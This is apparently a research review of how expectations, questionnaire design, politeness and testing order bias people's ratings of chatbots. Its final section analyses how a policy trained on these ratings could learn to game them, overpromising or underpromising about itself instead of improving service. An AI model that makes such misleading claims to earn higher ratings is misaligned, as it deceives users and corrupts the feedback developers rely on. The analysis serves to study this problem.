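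Showing workers the user's next message probably brings their ratings closer to the user's own view. Their usefulness ratings correlated with two experts' ratings of the user's satisfaction at .55 when the message was hidden and .66 when it was visible. This is only modest support, because the experts were not the users either. GPT-3.5 did the same ratings and gave lower usefulness scores than the workers. Its scores did not change significantly when it saw the message, so it apparently made less use of the user's reaction. Current models may well do better.

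The slider started at 0, which the researchers chose as a neutral position, but 0 is also the lowest possible rating and could be an anchor. Every worker started there, so the starting position can't explain the differences in the table. Also, 60% of the ratings were multiples of five, so many workers treated the 101-point scale as one with about 21 points.

### Politeness to the one who asks

A user's answer may also depend on who is asking. Reeves and Nass (1996) point out that you would probably be polite if a book's authors phoned to ask how you liked it, and franker if somebody else called. They found the same pattern in people's politeness to computers, which Dahlbäck mentions.

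In the first of two experiments in *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance. They gave their ratings on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Ratings were more favourable when people gave them on the same computer. If the groups were equal in size, each had only ten people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

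Nass and his colleagues expected politeness to make answers more positive and also less varied, because people who are being polite tend to say much the same thing. This is another way a questionnaire can produce ratings that agree with each other without being accurate.

People are probably less polite to computers than to other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. Politeness to a modern chatbot may fall between the two, because users know it is a machine but it has just been helping them in fluent sentences, and its rating buttons often sit directly below its last message. We can't tell from the 1999 experiment how large the effect is in that setting, but the effect would matter a good deal if a policy could ask for its own rating.

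When a human researcher asks the questions, the effect on people's answers can be very large. *Yours is better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports 450 interviews in Bangalore in which people compared two video clips on smartphones. When the clips were identical, people were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had worked on. If this ratio compares the numbers who chose each clip, about 71% chose the interviewer's and 29% the other. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, the ratio rose to 5, or about 83% against 17% on the same reading. People favoured the interviewer's clip even when it was obviously worse.

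These interviews were face to face, many participants differed greatly in social status from the interviewer, and the product was a video. An anonymous crowd worker who rates a chatbot online has less reason to please anyone. But in laboratory studies of dialogue systems, the developer is often in the room, and participants can usually guess which system the developer hopes will win.

### Which effects can change the ranking?

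A bias that adds the same amount to every system's score doesn't change the differences between them. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) illustrate this in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* with two groups of raters. One group gives two chatbots 3.0 and 3.5, and the other gives them 4.0 and 4.5, so both rate the second chatbot half a point higher. In the earlier sum, Q can change the ranking only if it differs between systems by more than their scores would differ without it.

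Even an equal shift misleads developers who compare scores collected in different ways. If they rated last year's chatbot without a reference reply and this year's with one, the new chatbot could appear 14 points better without having improved. Scores can also shift when the form stays the same. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) noticed that scores for single chatbots depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different crowd workers were online, so they tested all their chatbots at the same time.

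An experiment by Finch and colleagues suggests that comparisons between chatbots mostly stay the same when the raters change. It used 400 conversations with four chatbots. The raters were 46 students who had held the conversations, eight students who only read them, 32 professional crowd workers and three chatbot developers. They often disagreed about individual conversations, though. On overall quality, agreement between the students who had chatted and the crowd workers was only .23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

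The groups agreed much more closely on the differences between chatbots. Excluding the developers, when the groups rated each chatbot on a five-point scale, the size of those differences rarely varied by more than d = 0.2 between any two groups. If one group finds a gap of 0.5 between two chatbots, another will probably find one too, but a gap of 0.1 could easily disappear or reverse. This gives some reason to trust annotators' comparisons of chatbots, even though their ratings of individual conversations often match users' ratings poorly.

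The developers saw larger differences between the chatbots than anyone else did, often by more than 0.4. There were only three developers, so we can't tell whether this comes from their expertise or their individual habits. Results also varied more between groups when raters chose the better of two conversations than when they scored each one.

Removing some raters from a group can change the results more than these comparisons suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed ratings of how harmful prompts to language models were, leaving out the people whose answers were most inconsistent. This reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any set of raters would flip some close votes, but removing people at random should not move the average much. People disagree more about harm than about satisfaction, so the effect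 on satisfaction ratings may be smaller.

The unit that people judge has a much larger effect on rankings than the choice of raters seems to. Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook, with three variants. One lacked its rule that every reply must have at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words), one was a much smaller model, and one had no training on dialogue data beyond Reddit posts. They used five methods, of which three show the problem well. Crowd workers either chose between two chatbots' replies at every turn while chatting, or compared transcripts of two complete conversations, or chatted with one chatbot and rated it from 1 to 5 at the end. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that BlenderBot won on the question of which sounded more human:

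| Variant | Choosing each reply | Comparing transcripts | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 79 | 77 | 59 |
| Smaller model | 54 | 61 | 66 |
| No dialogue training | 93 | 54 | 73 |

If we rank the variants by how well they did against BlenderBot, the order in the final ratings is the reverse of the order in the transcripts. The variant without dialogue training comes closest to BlenderBot in the transcripts and is furthest behind in the final ratings. Workers did not compare the variants directly with one another, but the differences between the top and bottom of each column are too large to be noise.

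The 93% figure is partly a result of how wins are counted. It is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won more turns than its rival, excluding the first turn. Counting every reply separately gives 81%. The same count gives 63% and 51% for the other two variants, so their order doesn't change.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the methods reveal different faults. Someone in the middle of a conversation immediately notices a reply that makes no sense, while someone skimming a finished transcript may not. Short replies look meagre only beside longer ones. The methods also used different kinds of rater, since annotators compared the transcripts, while the workers who chose replies or gave a final rating had chatted with the system themselves.

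Final ratings may also depend more on later replies than on earlier ones. When workers rated every reply as well as the whole conversation, their ratings of later replies predicted the final score better than their ratings of earlier ones. A chatbot that starts badly and improves might therefore score higher than one that starts well and gets worse, even if both give the same number of good replies.

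The order in which a questionnaire asks about several items can also change how they rank. In *Order Effects in Usability Questionnaires*, 96 users of a German economics library rated its homepage and up to three of its online services from memory, on a usability scale from 0 to 100. The publishing portal had the highest average score of the four (83.00) among users who rated the homepage first, but the lowest (68.67) among those who rated the homepage last. None of the other scores changed significantly.

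The study attributes this to the library's good reputation. The homepage reminded people that the portal belonged to the library, which the portal's design didn't make obvious. People needed no such reminder for the other services. Only 15 people rated the portal in each order, so the true effect is probably smaller than 14 points. But a company could easily produce the same effect by asking customers what they think of the brand just before asking about its chatbot.

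The remaining effects depend on how a study applies them. People are more polite about a computer when it asks for its own rating. This should roughly cancel out if every system does so, but it would favour a chatbot that asks in the chat window over one whose users get a survey by email. The wish to please an interviewer is a bigger problem, because the interviewer has usually built only one of the systems, and Dell and colleagues found the effect strong enough to make people prefer the worse product. Hiding the earlier conversation from readers probably helps a system that ignores what the user has said more than one that remembers it, since readers can't see what was ignored.

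Santhanam and colleagues report averages over all three chatbots, so we don't know whether the 14-point increase from the reference reply was the same for each chatbot or came mostly from one.

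## Does the order in which systems are tried change their scores?

### Nine travel systems in nine days

In the Communicator evaluation of 2000, most ratings came from people who had recently used a competing system. That June, Walker and colleagues had 72 people call nine telephone travel systems. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, but the order of the systems varied between callers. The tasks were seven prescribed trips and two that callers chose themselves, and the calls took nine days (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002, *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*).

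Varying the order stopped any one system from always coming last or always getting the hardest trip. But because the tasks came in a fixed order, a change in ratings between the first call and the last could reflect practice, fatigue or different trips. The experiment produced 662 dialogues, and only 49 callers reached all nine systems. Dropouts can upset a balanced design, because if people give up after a terrible system, only the patient callers remain to rate the systems in later positions.

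Walker and colleagues came to suspect that callers adapted to the least flexible system. A caller who learns that one system understands only short answers such as "Denver" may keep giving short answers to a system that could have handled a whole sentence, which hides the better system's advantage. For 2001 they planned to have people use a single system repeatedly. They based this plan on judgement and did not measure an effect of system order on satisfaction.

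In the 2001 evaluation, the organisers assigned each caller to one of eight systems, as planned. Callers could reach the systems on a toll-free number for six months. Some callers planned four real trips, while others also did six prescribed tasks. Walker and colleagues say they wanted callers to learn how their system worked, systems to adapt to their callers, and conditions to resemble ordinary use.

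Satisfaction with round trips was higher in 2001, when each caller used one system, than in 2000, when callers tried nine systems in nine days. This rise can't be attributed to callers having no earlier system to compare, because the systems had also improved, all the 2001 callers were frequent travellers, and they received a bonus for completing an itinerary. The PARADISE formula explained 27% of the variance in satisfaction in 2001, down from 38% in 2000. The researchers suggest several reasons, including more varied tasks and the change to one system per caller. Perhaps people who try nine systems develop a common standard, while people who know only one each have their own.

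Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues (2002), in *DARPA Communicator*, compared callers' satisfaction with the eight systems tested in 2001. System 6 could not book cars or hotels, yet its callers were significantly more satisfied than those of systems 1 and 3, which offered both. Someone who had only ever called system 6 might not have missed these options. But system 6 also recognised speech better than system 3, and a larger share of its callers got at least a flight than with system 1 (87% against 73%), so its higher ratings may have had nothing to do with what callers were used to. Repeating the comparison with callers who had tried the other systems could help show whether that experience affects ratings.

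Using one system per caller also means that differences between callers, and in how they learned to use the system, no longer cancel out. Half of the sites gave callers the site's own web page before the first call, often with instructions or a sample dialogue, so the scores partly reflect differences in this introductory material.

### Practice, fatigue and carryover

An order effect is any change in a system's rating caused by its position in the order of testing. Practice and fatigue depend only on that position. People phrase their requests better with practice, so later systems work better for them. People also become bored or impatient as they tire, which may lower later ratings.

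Carryover depends on which system came before. After a good system, users may rate the next one lower (contrast) or higher (assimilation) than they otherwise would. The adaptation that Walker and colleagues suspected is also carryover, but it works through the user's behaviour. A caller who keeps speaking in single words after using one system gets different service from the next, even if her standards haven't changed.

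Practice and fatigue effects can be hard to detect. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026), 81 people played three negotiation games with help from AI. Their average scores in the first, second and third games were 0.556, 0.557 and 0.611. The rise in the third game was not statistically significant, but its size was about d = 0.26, so a modest practice effect remains possible. These scores measure how well people did in the games, not how they rated the AI.

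Clemmensen and Borlund (2016), in *Order effect in interactive information retrieval evaluation*, looked for signs of fatigue in 20 students who each did four web searches, ten in a fixed order and ten in varied orders. Several students reported getting tired, but on average the students entered more queries in the last search (10.9) than in the first (7.0) and visited more pages (40 against 34). Queries also rose from 6.8 to 12.3 in the group with varied orders, so the topic of the last search probably doesn't explain the increase.

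Clemmensen and Borlund suggest that a wish to finish well may have outweighed tiredness. Participants may also have entered more queries because their searches were going badly. Six of the nine measures of behaviour showed no clear order effect, and the sample was too small for significance tests. The study shows that tired participants don't necessarily do less. It doesn't show whether they rate systems more harshly, because Clemmensen and Borlund did not collect satisfaction ratings.

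### Two systems in two orders

The usual remedy for order effects is to have half the participants try system A first and the other half system B. An invented example shows what this balancing can and cannot do. Suppose A would score 4.0 and B 3.0 without order effects. Whichever system comes second loses 0.2 because participants are tired. B loses another 0.6 when it follows A, because A was so much better, and A gains 0.2 when it follows B.

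| Order | Rating of A | Rating of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4.0 | 3.0 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 2.2 | 1.8 |
| B, then A | 4.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Average of both | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The true gap is 1.0, but the balanced experiment gives 1.4. Balancing does remove the effect of fatigue from the gap, because each system comes second for half the participants and so loses 0.1 on average. It doesn't remove carryover, which costs B 0.3 on average and gives A 0.1. (The order B, then A gives the right answer only by luck, because A's gain from contrast happens to equal its loss from fatigue.)

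In general, if c_A is the carryover to A when it follows B, and c_B the carryover to B when it follows A, then

balanced gap = true gap + (c_A − c_B) / 2

In this example, the measured difference is 1.0 + (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.4. Carryover cancels only if it shifts both systems' scores by the same amount in the same direction. Contrast raises the better system's score and lowers the worse one's, so a balanced experiment will exaggerate the difference between them whenever contrast occurs.

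Adaptation to an inflexible system has the opposite effect. Suppose A is the flexible system and loses 0.4 when it follows B, because callers are still using short answers, while B is unaffected. Half the callers in a balanced design try A second, so its average score falls by 0.2 and the gap, leaving out contrast, is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. If Walker and colleagues were right about their callers, the scores from 2000 understated the advantage of the best systems, unless contrast offset the effect.

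Using only the ratings of whichever system each person tried first gives 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0, the true gap. But this discards half the ratings and makes the experiment between-subjects, which requires more people. If the 72 Communicator callers had started evenly across the nine systems, each system would have had only eight first calls. Comparing two groups of eight gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if Cohen's d is at least about 1.5.

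Experimenters can test for carryover by adding each person's two ratings and comparing the totals between the two orders. In the example, people who tried A first give a total of 6.2, and people who tried B first give 7.0. Fatigue can't cause this difference, since both groups rated one system second. The difference of 0.8 equals c_A − c_B, and subtracting half of it from the balanced gap gives 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. This corrected gap uses all the ratings, but it is algebraically identical to the difference between the first ratings, so it has the same noise.

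The test for carryover also needs a large sample, so a study that is large enough to show which system is rated higher can be far too small to check whether carryover affected the size of the gap. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a person's two ratings correlate at .5, a study needs about ten people for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.0 between the systems, but about 150 for the same chance of detecting the difference of 0.8 in the totals.

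### Experiments that report the effect of order

Recent studies of dialogue systems often balance the order in which participants try them. *MindfulAgents* (2026) did so with three meditation systems, each used for about ten minutes, and *Thinking While Speaking* (2025) did so with 18 people who tested voice assistants. But few published experiments report how satisfaction with whole dialogue systems changed with the order. The closest evidence comes from small studies of robots and from studies of the order of events within a single chatbot.

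In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants saw a robot with a cute appearance and an ordinary one, in either order. They gave the robot they saw first a higher overall rating (3.86) than the one they saw second (3.35). Their ratings of cuteness show a pattern much like the invented example:

| | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Cute robot | 3.71 | 4.29 |
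| Ordinary robot | 3.14 | 2.43 |

People rated the cute robot as cuter, and the ordinary one as less cute, when they had seen the other robot first. The gap between the two robots' ratings is 1.21 when averaged over both orders but only 0.57 when each robot was seen first, so contrast may have doubled the apparent difference. The researchers likewise suspect that people used the first robot as a baseline.

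These numbers are very uncertain. All four averages are multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven people saw the robots in each order. The two groups' totals differ by 1.29 (7.43 against 6.14), but a difference that large could easily arise by chance with so few people. Cuteness is also easier to compare at a glance than conversation quality.

*When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) reports a negligible effect of order. Of 32 people who tried two robot systems, 13 preferred the first they tried, 16 preferred the second and three had no preference. With only 29 people stating a preference, the true share who prefer the second could be anywhere from about 37% to 73%, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect.

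Asking which system people prefer is also a poor way to detect contrast. Someone who thinks A is slightly better than B will choose A whether or not contrast exaggerates the difference. Contrast could therefore distort ratings even when people choose the first and second systems equally often.

There is better evidence that the order of events within one chatbot matters. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, randomly assigned 257 people to use a banking and insurance chatbot for three tasks. For most of them, the chatbot failed to understand one request, apologised and gave up. The failure always concerned the same request, but this came first, second or third. Afterwards, participants rated how far they could rely on the chatbot in general, on a scale from 1 to 7:

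| When the chatbot failed | High-stakes tasks | Low-stakes tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First task | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Second task | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Third task | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The chatbot failed once in each of the last three rows, but people trusted it less the later it failed. The difference in trust between a failure in the first task and one in the third is about d = 0.6. Trust in the chatbot's help with individual tasks recovered quickly after a failure. People whose first task failed rated their trust at about 1 for that task and about 6 for the second.

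The questionnaire about overall trust came at the end, so a failure in the third task was fresh in participants' minds. We don't know whether the difference would last until the next day. The questionnaire also measured trust rather than satisfaction, though a user who can't rely on a customer service chatbot has little reason to be satisfied with it. If the same thing happens when people rate several systems, a system's score will depend both on the systems that came before it and on whether its worst moment came early or late in the conversation.

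### Ratings in a long sequence

Annotators usually judge many items in a row, so each item is a potential source of carryover to the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in existing sets of ratings by crowd workers. None of the sets concerned dialogue systems. They used a regression of this form:

score = b₀ + b₁ × previous score + b₂ × quality + noise

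Quality here is an expert's judgement or the average of many workers' scores. If workers judge every item on its merits, b₁ is zero. A positive b₁ means scores move towards the previous score, as in assimilation, and a negative b₁ means they move away from it.

When workers rated machine translations on a 100-point slider, b₁ was .03 for reliable workers and .19 for workers whose scores had failed quality checks. Among the reliable workers, b₁ fell from .044 in the first third of the session to .015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale.

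In two tasks with only two possible answers, b₁ was negative. In one of them, workers judged which of two events happened first. After Mathur and colleagues excluded workers who gave the same answer every time, b₁ for this task was −.51, so giving one answer lowered the odds of giving it again by about 40%. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after several answers of one kind the other is due. In a fourth task, rating the emotions in news headlines, reliable workers showed no significant effect.

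For the translations, sentences that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than sentences that followed a poorly rated one. Mathur and colleagues think a difference this large could change the ranking of systems. But the regression coefficient of .03 for reliable workers implies a smaller effect of about 0.07 standard deviations (.03 × 2.2), since the average scores of the top and bottom thirds of a normal distribution are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. Some of the remaining difference may reflect the sentences themselves, because the comparison doesn't appear to adjust for their quality.

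Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the difference only to 0.12, because they all saw the sentences in the same order. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could inflate a system's score by always placing its output after a good translation. If each system's output appears in random positions, the effect mostly cancels out when systems are compared, though scores for individual sentences remain biased.

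Contrast also appears in some other rating tasks. Clemmensen and Borlund describe a 1988 study by Michael Eisenberg and Carol Barry in which people judged how relevant documents were. People tended to rate the documents too low when they were ordered from most to least relevant, and too high when the order was reversed. Eisenberg and Barry thought that people avoid the ends of a scale until they know what is coming. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give a text a lower subjectivity score after several very subjective ones.

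These results suggest that when an annotator reads a dozen transcripts in a row, the earlier ones influence how they rate the later ones, but the direction of that influence is unclear. The results are also weak evidence about users, who try far fewer systems and spend much longer with each.

### Systems people used before the study

Most participants have used other chatbots before an experiment, so they can compare even the first system they try with earlier ones. In *Talking Surveys* (2025), one participant praised the study's AI assistant as more intuitive than the customer service bots they had used on websites. If users' standards rise, an unchanged chatbot could get lower ratings.

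*The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions* (2025) compares user satisfaction with MIBot before and after the release of ChatGPT. MIBot is a chatbot that encourages smokers to quit by asking scripted questions and reflecting on their answers. In November 2022, two weeks before the release, 143 people talked to it. In May 2023, 129 different people talked to the same version. The satisfaction score combined users' ratings of MIBot's empathy, the positivity of three words they chose to describe it, and whether they suggested an improvement.

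Satisfaction was significantly lower in the second group, in May, than in the first, in November (p = .001). Based on the reported test statistic, a random person from the November group would be more satisfied than a random person from the May group about 61% of the time, or roughly d = 0.4. The difference came mainly from empathy ratings.

ChatGPT may well have raised people's standards, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use it, and other things could have changed in six months. Smith and colleagues had found that ratings of the same chatbot can vary depending on the day they are collected. If ChatGPT was the cause, the people who knew it best should have been the least satisfied with MIBot. The study's abstract reports that familiarity with ChatGPT was associated with longer replies and a greater increase in how important quitting seemed, but it does not mention a link with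 satisfaction. Comparing the 83 people in the second group who had used ChatGPT with the 46 who hadn't would be more informative than comparing November with May, though early users of new chatbots may differ in other ways.

### When the earlier system is the old version

When developers update a system, all its existing users have tried the old version first. Developers therefore cannot balance the order among these users, and they have no control group that tried the new version first.

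Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed 354 participants a program that supposedly found faces in blurred photographs. The program drew a box around each face, and participants confirmed the box or moved it. In the first session, the program was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the program was supposedly updated. In the second session, everyone saw the same photographs and the program was right 60% of the time.

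People gave the updated program similar ratings whichever program they had started with, which is evidence against a strong contrast effect. Such an effect should have made those who started with the worst program like the updated one most. Their average rating of its accuracy and trustworthiness was 3.38 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.43 for people who saw no change and 3.34 for people who had started with the best program. Given the size of the groups, a true difference of more than about 0.35 points between those who started with the worst program and those who started with the best is unlikely.

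Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear about an update. However, every group that saw the change was told of an update, so the experiment doesn't test this. In a related experiment with 359 people, the program improved or got worse halfway through a single session, with no update, and the final ratings again hardly differed (3.06 and 3.13). People may not be very sensitive to order in this task. Checking a box around a face for a few minutes is also very different from relying on a chatbot for a year.

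The best-known update that users disliked was OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT after launching GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it when users objected, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Users explicitly compared the new model with the old one. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic". They did the same with GPT-5.1, the next update. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) quotes a Reddit complaint that GPT-5.1 was returning nonsense in ten seconds on tasks that normally took a minute.

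These are comments from people who chose to post, not satisfaction ratings from a representative group. They show that people judge the new version against the old one, but not how much this changes their scores. Some complaints also describe plain faults, which a new user would dislike just as much.

Contrast alone can't explain why users would prefer an old model to a better one, because it only exaggerates a difference that they already notice. Contrast could make a slightly less warm model seem cold to someone who cares about warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested whether the models differed in warmth and concluded that empathy had not changed. If so, users may have been reacting to a difference in style, or to losing something they were attached to.

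Another likely cause is lost practice, similar to what Walker and colleagues suspected in 2000. Users quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks, refining their prompts and building their work around its output. Those habits may have worked less well with GPT-5. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to the new model and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

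*StorySage* (2025) tested a system that interviews people and helps them write an autobiography. One group tried both StorySage and a simpler system, while another tried only StorySage. This design could help estimate carryover by comparing the StorySage ratings of people who had just used the simpler system with those of people who had not. To study an update, developers could give a random half of new users the old version for a month before switching them to the new one, and start the other half on the new version.

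Anyone comparing an old and a new version of a system would need to collect ratings for some time after users switch. Suppose users practised with each version would rate the old one 4.0 and the new one 4.2, but at first old habits lower the new version's rating by 0.5 and contrast with the old version raises it by 0.1. In the first week, existing users give the new version 3.8, and the update looks like a mistake. As they adjust and forget the old version, their ratings rise to 4.2, and the model seems to improve although nobody has changed it.

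## What would a policy rewarded by these ratings learn?

A developer who sees ratings dip after an update can consider whether users just need time to adjust, but training does not take the cause of a rating into account. It makes choices that preceded high ratings more likely and choices that preceded low ratings less likely. What a policy learns from the effects of expectation, questionnaire and order therefore depends on whether its choices can change those effects.

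### Influences outside the policy's reach

Advertising reaches users before the conversation starts, the company sets the wording of the questionnaire, and in a randomised experiment chance decides which system a user tried earlier. All of these can affect ratings, but the policy can't earn reward through them because its replies can't change them.

Strict and generous groups of raters can find the same gap between two chatbots, and a constant offset in one user's ratings likewise cancels when training compares replies to that user. Many methods for training language models generate several replies to the same message, score each one, and reinforce those that score above their average. Subtracting the average removes anything that adds the same amount to every score, such as the user's strictness or the effect of an advertisement she saw that morning.

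Real users seldom rate several replies to the same message, so these scores usually come from a reward model, a program trained to predict ratings. If training uses live ratings directly, a worse reply may score higher because it went to a more generous user. When replies are assigned at random, these errors average out over many users, so they slow learning but don't bias it.

The offset doesn't always cancel. A user who gives everything a 5 leaves no difference to learn from. A more serious problem arises when an outside influence changes at the same time as the policy. If a company launches a new version in the week of a campaign that adds 0.3 to everyone's ratings, a version that deserves 0.2 less than the old one will look 0.1 better. The company may then keep the worse version, even though the policy has not learned to use the campaign.

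### Influences within its reach

If the policy chooses its greeting, training on these ratings can change that greeting. It can also change the policy's claims about itself, its predictions of success ("I should be able to find that") and, in some systems, when it asks for a rating.

Khadpe and colleagues recommend this kind of move to human designers. Modest descriptions of their bot made people less willing to try it but raised its ratings among those who used it. They therefore suggest presenting a bot as highly competent at first, then lowering expectations just after the conversation begins, for instance by having it say that it is still learning and ask for patience. They also suggest having a bot introduce itself as a trainee who will grow into a professional. A designer who follows this advice makes one deliberate choice, whereas a policy that picks its own words could learn the same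 opening merely because conversations that began that way ended in higher ratings.

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2011) describes ELVIS, an early system that read people their email over the telephone and learned its opening line through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. One opening told callers how many new messages they had and which commands they could say. The other only told them that ELVIS had their mail and left them to ask for what they wanted. During training, ELVIS picked between the two at random and kept to the same style for the rest of the call. The openings differed in how much guidance they gave, but the method would have worked the same way for a boastful line and a humble one.

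### What has to be true before a policy can learn this

Four conditions have to hold together.

The statement must fall inside the rewarded episode, meaning the stretch of conversation whose choices a given reward affects. In NJFun, the telephone guide to activities in New Jersey, the only reward came at the end of the call. Training passed it back to earlier choices through a standard equation, which *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* gives as

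Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of saying a in situation s, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward, although R is a user's rating elsewhere. P is the probability that situation s′ follows, the maximum is over what the system could say next, and γ discounts later rewards. A greeting earns no immediate reward, so its whole value comes from the sum, which depends on where the greeting tends to lead. The system must keep a record of what it said because, as Walker points out, two choices that lead to the same recorded situation get the same value. ELVIS therefore had to store which opening it had used. A language model's record is normally the text of the conversation, which includes every claim the model has made.

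The policy must also vary the statement, because a system can't learn what an option is worth without trying it. For this reason, the training version of NJFun chose at random among options that its designers considered sensible. A system that always gives the same greeting can't learn whether a different one would work better. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their claims about themselves vary without anyone planning it, but a claim that a model almost never makes may come up too rarely to affect what the model learns.

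A policy can learn to open with a statement such as "I'm still learning" only if the statement affects its reward. NJFun asked callers at the end of each call for a verdict of "good", "so-so" or "bad", but the researchers trained it on task completion, so a greeting that only made callers more forgiving would not have raised its reward. ELVIS took its reward from a PARADISE formula, which predicts satisfaction from measures such as task success. To the extent that such a formula uses only the log, an opening can change the reward only by changing the call. Wording alone can more easily affect the score from a reward model that reads the whole transcript. If users who saw "I'm still learning" gave higher ratings, the model can learn to give a higher score to any transcript that contains the sentence.

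The last condition is that no other part of the reward cancels the gain. Walker argues that satisfaction alone is an inadequate reward because a system can't succeed unless it helps users complete their tasks. Adding task success to the reward helps, but it doesn't penalise false claims that leave the task unharmed. A direct penalty has to be large if checks miss most false claims. If a false claim gains 0.3 points and checks catch one in five, the penalty must exceed 1.5 points to outweigh the gain on average.

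### A better service or a different promise

The earlier formula for ratings shows what is at stake. Write k for a − c, the strength of assimilation minus the strength of contrast (this is not the weight called k in Oliver's model). Then

R = q + k(e − q)

where q is the quality of the service, e is what the user expects, and the rating R now serves as the reward. Suppose a policy gives a service worth 3 and describes it accurately, so that users expect 3 and rate it 3. Training could then move the policy towards a slightly better service, worth 3.2, or towards a claim that shifts expectations by a full point. The reward changes as follows:

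| Change in the policy | k = 0.3 | k = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Service improves by 0.2 | +0.14 | +0.26 |
| Claim raises expectation by 1 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Claim lowers expectation by 1 | −0.30 | +0.30 |

With positive k the policy learns to overpromise, and with negative k it learns to underpromise. In both columns, the misleading claim raises the rating more than the better service does. To raise the rating as much as the claim, the service would have to improve by 0.43 points when k is 0.3 and by 0.23 points when k is −0.3. Assimilation (positive k) is the worse case if training is meant to improve the service, because it rewards exaggeration and also reduces the reward for real improvements.

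These comparisons depend on k. For the changes in the table, the claim raises the rating more than the better service does only if k is above about 0.17 or below −0.25. The results of Khadpe and colleagues implied a k of roughly −0.64, well below −0.25. With that k, improving the service by 0.39 points would raise the rating only as much as a description that lowered expectations by one point. But this estimate comes from one small experiment.

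Training can reinforce both better service and claims about the system that earn higher ratings, but the claims are easier to find. A language model can already write "I'm new at this" or "I'm excellent at this", so training only needs to make one of them more frequent. Better service may require changes that wording can't supply. For example, ELVIS could learn which opening to use, but that would not improve its speech recogniser.

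The formula also makes extreme claims look best. But if contrast takes over when the gap between expectation and experience is large, as in the combined view, the policy would probably learn to overstate only moderately, which would also be harder to notice.

An experiment that finds no average effect doesn't show that a policy has nothing to gain, because k may be positive for some tasks and negative for others. Suppose k is 0.3 when a chatbot writes slogans, which are a matter of taste, and −0.3 when it books tickets, which users can check. An experiment that gives everyone the same modest greeting, with equal numbers of both tasks, would find no average effect. But a policy that adapts its claims to the task could gain 0.3 each time by praising its slogans in advance and playing down its chances of finding a ticket.

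### How few ratings it takes

A between-subjects comparison of two greetings, with a 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

ratings per greeting. Detecting effects as large as the two that Morabito and colleagues found between oversold and undersold users (d = 0.43 and 0.66) takes about 85 and 36 ratings per condition. A popular chatbot could collect them within minutes.

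However, these effects were on expectations before use, and a landing page full of scores may influence users more than a sentence in a greeting. If the effects on final ratings were half as large, detecting them would take four times as many ratings, about 340 and 144 per condition. The difference of d = −0.48 that Khadpe and colleagues found in usability ratings after use is more relevant, and detecting it would take about 68 ratings per condition. Even an effect of d = 0.1, too small for most laboratory studies to detect, would need only about 1,570 per condition.

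ELVIS was trained on 219 calls from 73 people, who did three tasks each. If about half of the calls began with each opening and all the calls were independent, they would have been enough to detect a difference of about d = 0.38. Calls by the same person are not independent, so the smallest detectable difference is somewhat larger, but ELVIS was a small research project rather than a commercial service.

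Training doesn't require statistical significance either. It shifts the policy a little after each batch of ratings, toward the responses rated higher in that batch. With only ten ratings for each greeting and a true effect of d = 0.43, the greeting that users tend to rate higher will have the higher average about 83% of the time, so many small shifts will add up in its favour. Choosing among thousands of phrasings is harder than choosing between two greetings, because each phrasing gets fewer ratings and some will do well by luck. A reward model reduces this difficulty by treating similar phrasings alike.

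### When the cost comes later

Overpromising may raise a user's rating today but lower her ratings in later sessions. Whether this discourages the policy from overpromising depends on how many later sessions training takes into account. Suppose an inflated promise adds 0.3 to this session's rating and takes 0.2 off each of the next two. The total effect is −0.1, but training that treats each session as a separate episode credits the promise with +0.3 and treats the later losses as unrelated noise.

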